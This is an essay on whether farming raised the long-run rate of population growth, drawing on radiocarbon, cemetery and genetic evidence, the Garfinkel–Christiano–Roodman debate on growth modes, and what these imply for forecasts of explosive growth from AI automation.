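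Population stayed within a factor of 1.25 of the trend about half the time, but over a single century it could rise or fall at more than ten times its long-run average rate. To test whether these swings were real, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial curves from steady growth. Several of the sharpest spikes probably came from the calibration curve, but many other swings were too large to be due to chance.

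They compared this rate with published estimates for other places. Growth in Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm, was the same within the margin of error, and the other estimates were also close.

| Population | Years ago | Growth per year | Way of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming and Colorado | 13,000 to 6,000 | 0.041% ± 0.003 | Foraging |
| North America | 13,000 to 800 | 0.05% ± 0.03 | Foraging, later some farming |
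| Australia | 5,000 to 0 | 0.04% | Foraging |
| World | 12,000 to 2,000 | 0.043% ± 0.011 | Mixed |

North America's population growth rate showed no lasting change when some peoples there took up farming. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming cannot be directly linked to faster long-run growth.

The world figure is the weakest of these comparisons. It comes from the HYDE database, which largely matches McEvedy and Jones's guesses, though the researchers treat it as an independent check. The narrow margin of error for Wyoming and Colorado covers only measurement and sampling errors. Without the correction for lost material, the rate is 0.053%, which differs from the corrected rate by four times that margin.

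The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado may also have been unusual, because their ancestors had reached an empty continent only a few thousand years earlier and the population might still have been filling it. Australia is a better comparison in this respect because people had lived there for tens of thousands of years. Its forager population still grew by about 0.04% a year over the last 5,000 years.

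Growth this slow requires births and deaths to balance almost exactly. The annual growth rate is approximately

r = ln(R) / T

where R is the average number of daughters per woman who survive to have children and T is the length of a generation. Using survival rates from modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman would give growth of 0.04% a year. With 4.15 births, R is 1% higher. Over a generation of about 25 years that adds 0.04 percentage points, which doubles the growth rate. If farming raised fertility by even one birth per woman, deaths must have risen almost as much, or population would have exploded.

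### More births and more deaths

Cemeteries suggest that fertility rose by more than one birth per woman. Where women have many children, the population is younger, so a larger share of the dead are young. Researchers therefore measure what share of the skeletons aged 5 or over are aged 5 to 19. They leave out younger children because their skeletons tend to be under-represented.

Bocquet-Appel (2008), in *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, applied this measure to 133 cemeteries in the northern hemisphere, dating each relative to the local start of farming. The share rose from 20% to 30% over the thousand years after farming began, which implies an increase from 5.2 births per woman to about 7. *When the world's population took off* gives a similar rise of two births per woman for cemeteries worldwide. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*,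 report a much larger estimated rise for the Levant, where farming began very early, from 4.5 births per woman to 10.

Bocquet-Appel attributes the increase to mothers having more energy available. Women in settled villages no longer carried small children over long distances, and crops gave them more calories than game and fish did. Both changes would let them conceive again sooner after a birth. When the Nunamiut of Alaska settled down between 1950 and 1965, their fertility also rose steeply within a generation.

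The skeletal measure tracks births but not deaths, so it does not show how fast population grew. Bocquet-Appel estimates that births rose from about 40 to 53 a year per 1,000 people. If deaths had stayed at 40, population would have grown by 1.3% a year and become some 360,000 times larger in a thousand years. Deaths must therefore have risen too. Bocquet-Appel suggests this was because villages had dirty water and no latrines, mothers breastfed less, and diseases spread from livestock.

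Bocquet-Appel assumes that populations grew by 0.1 to 0.2% a year under farming, a rate considered typical of preindustrial populations, and sets deaths in the model to match. That growth rate is two to five times the rate in Wyoming and Colorado, but because it is an assumption, it is not evidence that growth was faster under farming.

The Levantine estimate is hard to reconcile with slow growth. For a population to stay the same size, about 45% of girls must survive to childbearing age if women have 4.5 births each, but only about 20% if they have 10. Bocquet-Appel's estimates of this share for the wider sample are 39% at the start of the transition and 29% at the end. If women in the Levant did have ten births each, either death rates in their villages were exceptionally high or the population grew very fast for a time.

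Direct evidence on deaths does not settle whether population growth later returned to its old rate. Wells and Stock cite average life expectancies of 21.6 years for foragers and 24.9 for farmers, a difference that is not statistically significant. They also warn that death rates during the transition may have differed from those before and after it. They conclude overall that farming greatly increased population by raising fertility, which is compatible with growth returning to its old rate once death rates had also risen.

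### Booms and collapses in Europe

Radiocarbon dates give a better idea of how long the fast growth lasted. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) combined 8,023 dates from 24 regions of central and northwestern Europe, measuring time in each region from the arrival of farming. Archaeologists date some well-known sites many times, so the team counted each phase of occupation only once.

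Population grew by an average of 0.172% a year for 420 years after farming arrived, then shrank by 0.024% a year for 840 years. It roughly doubled, then fell by almost a fifth, ending about 1.7 times as large as at the start. Growth over the full 1,260 years averaged 0.041% a year, the same as among the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado. The exact match is partly luck, since the average depends on where the cycle ends. Measuring only the first four centuries would give a growth rate four times as high.

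The central Mediterranean had a similar boom. In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023) estimated population trends from 5,263 dates at 1,330 sites. Population started rising when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and then declined for roughly a thousand years. Further booms and declines followed. The researchers conclude that the original increase was sustained in the long run, despite these large swings.

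Some European evidence does point to faster growth under farming. Downey and colleagues also fitted separate trends to forager and farming sites. Forager sites increased by about 0.012% a year before farming arrived, and farming sites increased by about 0.092% a year afterwards, some 7.5 times as fast. Part of this difference arises because the second trend counts only farming sites and omits the loss of forager sites as farmers replaced foragers.

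The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the foragers' rate, which is close to zero. Downey and colleagues describe no correction for lost material, and applying the formula above would reduce both rates by 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points, leaving almost no growth among the foragers. Downey and colleagues' cemetery data also show no trend before farming. European forager populations may therefore have grown more slowly than those in North America and Australia, in which case farming sped up growth more in Europe than the comparison with Wyoming and Colorado suggests.

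### Genetic evidence of earlier growth

A growing population accumulates many new mutations that have had little time to spread. An unusually large number of rare variants in people today is therefore a sign of past growth, and geneticists can estimate when that growth began by counting the mutations that separate lineages.

Some of these studies find that population growth coincided with farming. Fu, Rudan and colleagues (2012), in *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe*, analysed 1,151 Europeans' mitochondrial DNA, which mothers pass to their children. They separated lineages typical of early farmers from those typical of foragers, and found that the population expanded as farming spread. Parkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that population growth became five times faster after people in Europe, southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa adopted farming.

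Other studies place the start of population growth much earlier. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2011), in *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time*, found that the main expansion in East Asia came before farming. *Autosomal Resequence Data Reveal Late Stone Age Signals of Population Expansion* found that the populations ancestral to both foragers and farmers in sub-Saharan Africa began expanding less than 50,000 years ago but before the end of the ice age. Their growth began before they took up different ways of life, so farming cannot have started it.

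The two sets of results can both be right, since population could have begun to grow in the ice age and then grown faster with farming. A farming lineage can also grow by spreading into land that foragers used to occupy, in which case the total population grows by less than the lineage does. The dates are uncertain too. *An earlier revolution* notes that dating from maternal DNA alone can be difficult, and Zahid and colleagues point out that attempts to convert genetic diversity into growth rates have given contradictory results. Even if the fivefold estimate is right, it is about a fiftieth of Hanson's 246.

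### What a radiocarbon growth rate measures

A population can grow at several percent a year for a few decades without leaving any sign in a radiocarbon curve. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested this with a simulated forager population that rose and crashed every 50 to 100 years, growing by 0.4 to 3% a year in good periods. They drew 5,000 dates from the simulation, added realistic laboratory errors and built a summed curve. The cycles disappeared, leaving only the slow change in average population, which followed the amount of food the environment could provide.

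Real foragers have gone through such cycles. Tax records of Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland, which begin in the 1550s, show population growth of 1 to 3% a year interrupted by crashes. One crash followed raids during a war between Sweden and Russia, and another followed a period of rapid growth, when the Sámi complained of hunger and a shortage of game.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen conclude that long-run radiocarbon growth rates reflect changes in the population a region can support, and provide little information about births and deaths. This undermines the estimate of 4.11 births per woman, but it matters less for the comparison between foragers and farmers, because Hanson's growth modes also describe long-run growth. If the supportable population rose at the same rate under both ways of life, farming did not start a faster growth mode.

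The corrections are a more serious problem for that comparison. Freeman, Gil and colleagues chose not to use the standard correction for lost material in the main analysis of *A model of long-term population growth* (2024). They argue that its parameters are very uncertain for the last 6,000 years, that losses vary with terrain, and that large settlements may preserve more material than small camps. The correction can also amplify noise.

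Counting every site equally probably understates growth under farming, because a village holds more people than a camp. Downey and colleagues estimate from modern and archaeological examples that a farming site represents two to eight times as many people as a forager site. If a region switched completely to farming during a 4,000-year series, ignoring this difference would lower its measured growth by 0.017 to 0.052 percentage points a year. Correcting a measured rate of 0.04% gives about 0.06 to 0.09%, or roughly one and a half to more than two times the foragers' rate. But the move from camps to villages happens only once, so it raises the average without making later growth faster.

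### How a level shift can look like a new growth mode

Freeman and colleagues offer a model that explains how farming could cause a boom without changing the long-run growth rate. In its simplest form, population p changes each year by

dp/dt = rp − Sp²/K

Here r is the population's maximum growth rate, K is the productivity of the food supply and S is the burden of living together in larger groups. The population stops growing when it reaches rK/S. If an innovation then doubles K, the growth rate jumps from zero to half of r, then falls back to zero as the population approaches a new limit twice as high. Growth over thousands of years requires K to keep rising or S to keep falling.

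Someone could easily mistake this level shift for a rate shift. Suppose 10,000 people live in each of three regions. In the first, they remain foragers, and the population the land can support rises by 0.04% a year. In the second, farming lets the land support six times as many people. Population grows by 0.5% a year until it reaches the new limit after 390 years, and then by 0.04% a year as before. In the third, farming permanently raises growth to 0.076% a year, Hanson's rate for the farming era.

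| Year | Foraging | Farming, level shift | Farming, rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 390 | 11,700 | 70,100 | 13,500 |
| 1,000 | 14,900 | 89,500 | 21,400 |
| 5,000 | 73,900 | 443,000 | 447,000 |
| 10,000 | 546,000 | 3.3 million | 20 million |

The populations in years 0 and 5,000 alone imply a doubling time of about 910 years for both farming regions, almost exactly Hanson's figure. Yet for the last 4,600 of those years, the second region's population grew no faster than the foragers'. Distinguishing the two regions requires figures for the first few centuries or for the period long after the transition. The European booms resemble the second region much more than the third.

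A sixfold increase in population under farming is plausible. Freeman and colleagues studied three areas of central west Argentina using radiocarbon dates, chemical traces of diet in human bones, and rainfall estimates from a climate model. In the two areas where people took up maize and other crops, population in the following centuries averaged between six and seven times the level expected from rainfall alone. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to infer the effect of rainfall from earlier periods with few people.

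Population growth then differed between the two areas. In the northern area, population expanded for nearly a thousand years and then again later, as people built larger settlements and stored food. In the central area, it jumped when crops arrived about 2,400 years ago and then fluctuated around the same level for some 1,200 years. People in both areas seem to have eaten similar amounts of maize. Freeman and colleagues suggest that crops alone bring a short burst of growth, and that a longer expansion needs further innovations, especially in how people organise themselves.

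To raise the long-run growth rate, farming would have to lead people to make further improvements more often, so that the level shifts came closer together. But foragers can innovate too. In the southern area, where nobody took up farming, population also twice rose beyond what rainfall would predict, as people apparently made more use of wild plants.

The speed of the initial growth also fits a level shift. In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) modelled competition between the two groups and fitted the model to radiocarbon dates from Denmark, eastern Iberia and the Japanese island of Kyushu. To explore how the model behaves, they let farmers increase by 1.5 to 7% a year, including migration, and foragers by 0.1 to 2.2%. Both ranges came from earlier research. At these rates, farmers in the model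 usually reached their population limit within a thousand years, if they reached it at all. Even 1.5% annual growth could not have lasted much longer, since it multiplies a population almost three million times in a thousand years.

*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) models how denser populations build up more culture, which in turn lets the land support more people. It suggests that farming may have been able to sustain itself only above a critical population or level of knowledge. This resembles the minimum scale that Hanson proposes for each growth mode, but the paper does not test the idea on the spread of farming.

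### Did climate or biology set the rate?

Zahid and colleagues argue that if growth was the same in such different places, something common to all humans must have controlled it. They suggest global climate, human biology or both.

Biology alone cannot explain growth of 0.04% a year, because that rate cannot have continued through the ice age. Zahid and colleagues calculate that a population growing at that rate to reach about a billion in 1800 would have numbered only a few individuals around 50,000 years ago. There were certainly more people than that, so average growth before the end of the ice age must have been slower. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* cites an estimate of 0.001 to 0.003% a year, and UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox* describes growth as close to zero for most of the last 150,000 years. Human biology changed too little at the end of the ice age to account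 for the increase.

Climate is a better candidate. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, note that the ice-age climate swung sharply from one millennium or century to the next. About 11,700 years ago it became warmer, wetter and much more stable, and the air contained more carbon dioxide, which helps plants grow. Farmers and foragers gradually came to rely more on plants. Richerson and his colleagues think the explosive potential of farming is hard to detect before the middle of this warm period. Cold could also shrink populations. *Large scale and regional demographic responses to climatic changes in Europe* finds that the number of radiocarbon-dated sites fell by more than half going into the last cold phase of the ice age.

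But a one-off improvement in climate would also produce only a level shift, so it cannot explain ten thousand years of growth unless conditions kept improving. A steadier climate might have allowed people to keep building on earlier improvements, whether or not they farmed. That would explain why both groups grew faster than in the ice age. It would not explain identical growth rates, but the evidence that the rates were identical is weak. The margin of error for North America, for example, runs from 0.02 to 0.08% a year.

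### The speed-up factor recalculated

Hanson's factor of 246 compares farming with the average of two million years of foraging, most of it before our species existed. Foragers who lived at the same time as the early farmers are a better comparison for measuring the effect of farming, because they had the same global climate. The factor is then the product of two steps:

- From foraging over two million years to foraging after the ice age, the doubling time falls from 224,000 years to about 1,690, a factor of 132.
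- From foraging after the ice age to Hanson's farming mode, it falls from 1,690 years to 909, a factor of 1.9.

Nearly all of the speed-up therefore comes from the first step, which does not involve farming. Even the factor of 1.9 may be too high, because it uses Hanson's estimate, which is based on guesses of world population. With the rate that Zahid and colleagues report for early farmers in Europe, the factor is about 1.

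| Growth before farming | Growth under farming | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Two million years of foraging, 0.0003% | Hanson's farming mode, 0.076% | 246 |
| Ice-age foragers, 0.001 to 0.003% | Hanson's farming mode, 0.076% | 25 to 76 |
| European forager sites, 0.012% | European farming sites, 0.092% | 7.5 |
| Wyoming and Colorado foragers, 0.041% | Hanson's farming mode, 0.076% | 1.9 |
| Wyoming and Colorado foragers, 0.041% | Early farming Europe, about the same | about 1 |

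The best estimate from comparisons with foragers of the same period is that farming multiplied the growth rate by 1 to 2, though this depends heavily on a few regions. The European site counts and the fivefold genetic estimate allow for a larger effect, but not one close to a factor of 246.

Using 1.9 instead of 246 lengthens the next doubling time in Hanson's forecast from 1.3 weeks to 3.4 years. If industry's doubling time is instead 15 years, the next one is about eight years, or growth of roughly 9% a year. That would be very fast by modern standards but well short of explosive growth.

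Hanson could keep the large factor by replying that growth did speed up more than a hundredfold at some point in the human past, and that the model requires only the jump, whatever caused it. The new growth mode would then include foragers in Australia and Wyoming as well as farmers in Europe, and a more stable climate would explain its beginning at least as well as a new technology would.

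## Whether the farming era was a separate step or part of one curve

The regional evidence makes a 250-fold speed-up under farming unlikely, but it does not settle whether growth accelerated in steps or along a curve. In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, compared the two accounts in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*. He found very little support for a curve that had been accelerating since the start of farming, and thought a single change around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. Roodman and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed this at length in the comments.

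### Growth before 1700

In both accounts growth speeds up around the Industrial Revolution, so they are hard to tell apart using data that include this period. Garfinkel gave the example of a population that did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by 2% a year. Anyone who fitted an accelerating curve to the whole series would find a scale effect B clearly above zero, even though the growth rate had changed only once. Garfinkel therefore gave little weight to Kremer's estimate of B, which came from the full series. Roodman thought this went too far, because Kremer had also checked whether the model's errors looked random, and a curve of the wrong shape tends to leave a pattern in them.

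The accounts differ more clearly about the farming era. If growth was exponential from the start of farming to about 1700, B should be zero for that period. Garfinkel fitted the curve to population estimates for this period alone and got a confidence interval for B from about −0.2 to 0.5. The interval includes zero, so exponential growth remains possible.

The interval is very wide. World population rose about 150-fold over these years, from 4 million to roughly 600 million. The growth rate would have risen 12-fold with a B of 0.5, but fallen by almost two-thirds with a B of −0.2.

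The result also depends on how much weight each interval between estimates gets. When Garfinkel weighted the intervals by their length, B was significantly above zero for most of the period. This was mainly due to the 5,000-year interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, in which population barely grew. Without that interval, B was not significantly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. The evidence for acceleration within the farming era therefore depends largely on whether the era includes those first 5,000 years.

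Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it exceeds 0. Any positive B makes growth superexponential, and Roodman's preferred estimate for world product is only 0.55. Garfinkel agreed, but had focused on a B of 1 partly because radiocarbon graphs are too rough to distinguish smaller values from zero. He said he would count reliable data as consistent with the curve only if B before 1700 was not significantly below 0.5. The regression's interval ends at about 0.5, almost exactly at that threshold, so the regression does not clearly reject Roodman's curve either.

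### Did the causes of growth change?

Garfinkel also doubted that one process could explain growth in such different economies. Human evolution may have been the main source of growth for most of the foraging era. Farmers cleared land, spread and improved crops and animals, and accumulated capital such as draft animals, which is hard for people who are always moving. In China between 200 and 1800, much of the growth seems to have come from new crops, such as early-ripening rice and later maize and potatoes, and from turning marshes and hillsides into fields. Science and fossil fuels became important only in the industrial era.

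In Kremer's theory, by contrast, more people produce more ideas throughout history. Roodman replied in the same discussion that economists use "technology" to mean anything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs, including its institutions and culture. Larger populations may try out more social arrangements and copy those that work. This broad definition makes Kremer's theory compatible with Garfinkel's examples but harder to test, because almost any source of growth counts as an idea.

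Christiano argued that a long list of causes of growth is a poor reason to expect a sudden break, because if seven things affect growth and each changes at its own time, total growth changes gradually. Garfinkel answered that many of them changed within the same few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, even if nobody can fully explain why. That answer works less well for farming, which people took up in different regions over some 8,000 years.

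Even if growth had different causes in each era, it need not have been steadily exponential within each one. Garfinkel thought that if the single curve was wrong, growth in each era had most likely been irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. Anton Howes, an economic historian, added that every new technology or conquest raises output by a limited amount, and then its effect on growth fades. Such gains can look like exponential growth when many come close together and like stagnation when they are further apart. If this describes the farming era, its doubling time of 900 years is only an average of bursts and pauses, and Hanson's speed-up factor does not compare two constant rates.

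### The cost of extra parameters

Christiano first argues that the curve is simpler. Three exponentials joined end to end have six parameters: three growth rates, two dates for the changes and a starting size. The simplest accelerating curve has three: B, the constant s and a starting size. A close fit is weaker evidence for a model with more parameters, because the extra parameters let it fit almost any data more closely.

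Someone who considers the two models equally likely must divide each model's probability among all its versions. If every parameter had ten equally plausible values, the curve would have 1,000 versions and the three exponentials a million, so each version of the three exponentials would start out a thousand times less likely than each version of the curve. To end up as likely as the best curve, the best version of the three exponentials would have to make the data a thousand times more probable than that curve does.

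Another commenter found this only mildly persuasive, because knowing what caused particular changes could easily outweigh a difference in complexity. But Christiano had already argued that people take three exponentials seriously mainly because of a traditional belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions. That belief is based on the same kind of guesswork as the population figures that Garfinkel distrusts. Garfinkel accepted that historians' accounts are weakly supported, but pointed out that historians draw on much more than estimates of world output.

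Christiano also argued that three exponentials fit badly after 1500, the only period with fairly reliable data, because growth kept speeding up for centuries. Garfinkel replied that such a transition could take several centuries and need not follow any simple formula. The figures are also less reliable than they look, since estimates of China's population still differed by up to 15% as late as the 1970s. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also gave population a one-off boost. These are fair reasons not to read too much into the exact shape of the curve. But allowing the transition to take any shape makes the three-exponential model even more flexible, when it is already more flexible than the single-curve model.

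### Running later growth backwards

If the farming era had one growth rate, growth before year 1 should match growth after it. Christiano tested this by supposing that growth between year 1 and 1700 was fivefold. The same rate over the previous 10,000 years would give

5^(10,000 / 1,700) = 5^5.88 ≈ 13,000-fold growth

If the population had grown as fast before year 1 as it did afterward, reaching 170 million in year 1 would have required only about 13,000 people in 10,000 BCE. The usual estimate for 10,000 BCE is 4 million, so growth must have been much slower before year 1 than after it.

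The calculation raises growth after year 1 to nearly the sixth power, so a modest error in the starting figure changes the answer greatly. Christiano acknowledged this and suggested that if the population figure for year 1 was wrong by half, growth afterwards might have been only twofold. He put the implied earlier growth at 100-fold, equivalent to doubling every 1,500 years, and called this far more plausible.

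The table repeats the calculation with different populations for year 1, assuming 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 600 million in 1700.

| Population in year 1 | Growth from year 1 to 1700 | Growth over the previous 10,000 years at the same rate | Estimated growth over those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 3.5-fold | 1,700-fold | 43-fold |
| 255 million (half as many again) | 2.4-fold | 150-fold | 64-fold |
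| 300 million (near the average of five other estimates) | 2-fold | 60-fold | 75-fold |

Growth clearly sped up if McEvedy and Jones's figure is right, but if the figure was 300 million, growth was slightly faster before year 1 than after. Whether growth accelerated at all therefore depends on which published estimate is used for a single date.

Christiano's argument also assumes that the farming era began in 10,000 BCE, while Hanson's farming mode becomes dominant only around 5000 BCE. If population had grown between 5000 BCE and year 1 at the rate McEvedy and Jones's figures give for the period after year 1, it would have increased 41-fold. Kremer's table shows a 34-fold increase, which is close. Christiano's calculation is therefore evidence against one steady growth rate since the first farmers, but not against the farming mode as Hanson dates it.

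Garfinkel objected that comparing two periods cannot show whether the difference is more than noise, and preferred a regression on all the data. Christiano thought a regression on growth rates would be more sensitive to noise, and wanted to compare dates as far apart as possible.

They also disagreed about how much the farming era matters. Christiano expects the time between accelerations to depend on how fast the economy is doubling, so he measures history in doublings instead of years. In Roodman's series, world product doubled about 7.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and about 8 times between 1500 and 2019. Hanson's population figures for foragers imply another 8.6 doublings before 10,000 BCE. Counted this way, the farming era is only about a third of the record, so its several thousand years of steady growth are much weaker evidence against the curve than they seem.

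### Food made and food found

Christiano accepts that the case for a real break is stronger for farming than for industry. He divides total food into "food we make" and "food we find". As in Hanson's sum of exponentials, total growth speeds up once people make more food than they find.

Christiano adds two reservations. Better technology may help people find food as well as grow it, which would make the shift from foraging to farming less sharp. The shift may also seem simple only because it happened so long ago that almost all the details are missing.

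In a simple sum of exponential curves with Hanson's growth rates, the change would take about 5,800 years, roughly half the time between the first farmers and the Industrial Revolution. Farming could therefore have started a new growth mode without a visible jump in world growth in any single century.

The growth rate before farming would be better evidence. Christiano agrees that zero growth, rather than slow growth, would undermine the idea of continuous acceleration, because the curve requires even small populations to grow. The figures for foragers are too poor to show whether growth was zero or slow.

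### A break around 1700

Roodman's own results give some support to a break at the Industrial Revolution, since his model underpredicts output in 1820, 1870 and 1913. The 1820 result is only mildly surprising. In an account for Open Philanthropy, he puts actual output that year at the 95th percentile of the paths the model simulates from data up to 1700. If equally extreme low values are counted too, the model would produce such a result about one time in ten, which matches the p-value of about 0.1 he gave in reply to Garfinkel. But three high values in a row are harder to attribute to chance, and Roodman thinks growth may be best seen as accelerating in episodes. He said his favourite part of Garfinkel's review was the radiocarbon evidence that farming, too, brought distinct accelerations in various regions.

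The physicist Victor Yakovenko found a sharper break when he refitted world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. In his fit, population first grows exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every 2,800 years, or doubling about every 1,940 years. Growth gradually accelerates after 3000 BCE, and around 1700 it switches to a much steeper hyperbolic curve.

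One equation describes the whole period before 1700:

growth rate = (1/T) × (1 + N/N₀)

Here N is population, T is 2,800 years and N₀ is 390 million. While population is far below 390 million, N/N₀ is tiny and growth is almost exponential. As population approaches and passes that level, the growth rate increasingly depends on population. By the 1690s, with about 580 million people, the rate has risen from 0.036% to 0.09% a year. Yakovenko then needs new values, with T at 593 years and N₀ at 443 million, and the rate jumps to 0.39%. With the old values, the equation would give only about 0.8 billion people today.

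Before the jump, the growth rate rises about as much as it would with a constant B of 0.2, which is well inside Garfinkel's interval. The jump in 1693 suggests that a single curve cannot cover both the farming and industrial eras. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* similarly dates the change to 1680–1690. The cause is less clear. Yakovenko attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels, but Garfinkel notes that coal made little difference to growth until the nineteenth century.

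Yakovenko's curve also has no step around 5000 BCE. It passes through about 23 million people at that date, more than four times the number in Kremer's table, so the long slow start and later surge disappear. The early figures come from a recent version of the HYDE database and are no more certain than Kremer's. Since they begin in 10,000 BCE, they cannot show whether growth sped up when farming started. But they show that Hanson's step depends on which population guesses a modeller uses.

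The dispute resumed in March 2022 in an online exchange about growth modes and AI. A defender of separate modes argued that the change to industry could not have been smooth because too much else had changed with it, including birth rates, city life and forms of government. A critic replied with estimates that British output grew by about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, and by 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. An economy growing at 0.6% a year doubles about every 115 years, which is far too fast for Hanson's farming mode and far too slow for his industrial mode. The defender conceded that the picture was less clear than it had seemed.

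The defender also sketched a model of growth modes with five parameters, one more than Roodman's equation. It draws the length of each mode and the size of each speed-up from probability distributions instead of fitting them one by one. Such a model would remove most of the curve's advantage in simplicity, though it would still have to fit the data. Participants disagreed less about farming, since even one who preferred the curve thought the move from foraging was probably a fairly clear break.

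### What the choice changes for a forecaster

Growth could accelerate again under either account. Garfinkel leans towards a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution. He thinks that someone fully convinced of separate steps, knowing that growth has jumped twice, should put the probability of at least one more jump above 50%, though lower than the curve implies. With only two past jumps, that probability depends heavily on what the forecaster assumed beforehand. Roodman thinks that believing in separate episodes need not lower the probability of an extreme acceleration, but he puts significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are over.

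The accounts differ more about timing. Christiano's version of continuous acceleration suggests that the next significant speed-up usually comes after a small multiple of the current doubling time. With the economy doubling every 20 to 24 years, that suggests a speed-up this century. If growth instead rises in a series of steps, the next step is much harder to date, because the growth modes need not last for similar numbers of doublings.

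The two views also explain differently why world growth has not accelerated in the last sixty years. Steady growth is normal within a growth mode, but a single curve predicts acceleration, so on that view its absence must be either a long run of bad luck or a sign that falling fertility has broken the feedback between output and population. Another thirty years of 3% growth would therefore be strong evidence against the single curve but would barely count against separate modes.

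In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that if better data ruled out continuous acceleration, the case for explosive growth would lose some historical support but would not collapse. Most standard growth models imply that fully automating both research and production would cause explosive growth, whatever happened in prehistory. He also thinks the true history might be a mixture, with continuous acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others.

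Garfinkel finds irregular growth the most likely alternative. It gives forecasters the least to extrapolate, because it has neither a typical speed-up factor nor a stable B. Christiano does not think this changes much in practice, because he concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from the historical record. That conclusion weakens the presumption that the future will resemble the recent past, but a forecaster who wants to say more has to study the technology itself.

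## What carries over from farming to AI

Hanson's forecast depends on how much growth sped up when people began to farm, but most other forecasts of AI-driven growth do not. Davidson and Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, need only the fact that growth rates have risen before, which they use to lower the burden of proof for explosive growth. More recently, researchers have mostly used the long record to explain why growth accelerated, and asked whether AI could restart the same process.

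### How forecasters use the long record

Ancient data matter for only part of Davidson's case. His main historical argument is that AI would restore the feedback between ideas, output and workers that made growth accelerate until about 1880. He also points out that models built to explain modern growth usually predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers. Finally, he argues that someone who trusts none of these models should still not rule out faster growth, because growth rates have risen so much over history and have been steady for only about 120 years.

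In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu use the long historical record to support a theory like Kremer's, except that ideas get harder to find. They acknowledge that the ancient data are disputed, but think the case for AI-driven growth would remain persuasive even if the theory fit history poorly.

The size of the farming speed-up does affect one of their estimates. They ask how likely it is that a new bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up by another factor of ten. In their count, growth has sped up about 30-fold since the farming era, or 1.5 factors of ten, and one bottleneck has appeared in that time, slow population growth. A rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives a probability of

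1 / (1 + x)

where x is the number of tenfold speed-ups so far. With x at 1.5, the probability is 40%. This count leaves out the step from foraging to farming. Adding Hanson's factor of 246 would raise x to 3.9 and lower the probability to 20%. Adding the factor of 1.9 from comparisons with foragers of the same period would lower it only to 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the 40% as a starting point, and finally judge it unlikely that such a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth.

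Work from 2025 and 2026 relies even less on farming. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) cites the Industrial Revolution as evidence that growth can accelerate. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) fits its model to American data since 1950. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues 2026) bases a simulation on trends in AI progress.

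Papers that still refer to ancient growth take an equation from it rather than a forecast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites Kremer's work on population and studies similar equations for AI systems that help build their successors. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) opens with von Foerster's doomsday curve, then describes the return of hyperbolic growth as "a hypothesis about software".

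### Machine labour and the restored feedback

Ever since falling fertility broke the old feedback from output to population, incomes in rich countries have grown steadily. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately sustained this. If so, growth will slow as population levels off. But if machines could do people's work, extra output would buy more machine workers and researchers, however few children people had.

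A short equation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that technology improves at a steady rate g, that the human population is constant, and that people reinvest a fixed share of what they produce. Long-run growth is then

growth of output = g / (1 − k)

where k is the share of output that comes from inputs people can buy more of as output rises. Better technology raises output, the extra output buys more of these inputs, and they raise output again. Each round is k times the size of the last, so together they multiply the original improvement by 1/(1 − k).

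- Without automated labour, k is about one-third, the share of machines and buildings. If technology improves by 1.3% a year, output grows by about 2%.
- With automated labour, only land and other natural resources stay fixed. Trammell and Korinek put their share below 5%. With k at 0.95, the same improvement in technology gives growth of 26%.

Growth can also accelerate if extra output pays for extra research. Using estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu work with an exponent of 0.32, which means that ten times as much research spending eventually makes technology about twice as good. Growth is then superexponential whenever

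k + 0.32 > 1

| Economy | Inputs that grow with output | k | k + 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, with land's share at one-third | People, animals and tools | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Industrial | Machines and buildings | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Automated | Machines, buildings and machine workers | 0.95 | 1.27 |

The industrial economy falls well short of the threshold, which fits the fact that growth hasn't accelerated since 1900, while the automated economy passes it easily. The farming economy lies almost exactly on it, but this estimate is rough because the 0.32 comes from modern American data and ideas may once have been easier to find. The feedback from machine labour could well be stronger than the feedback under farming, since land limits a modern economy much less.

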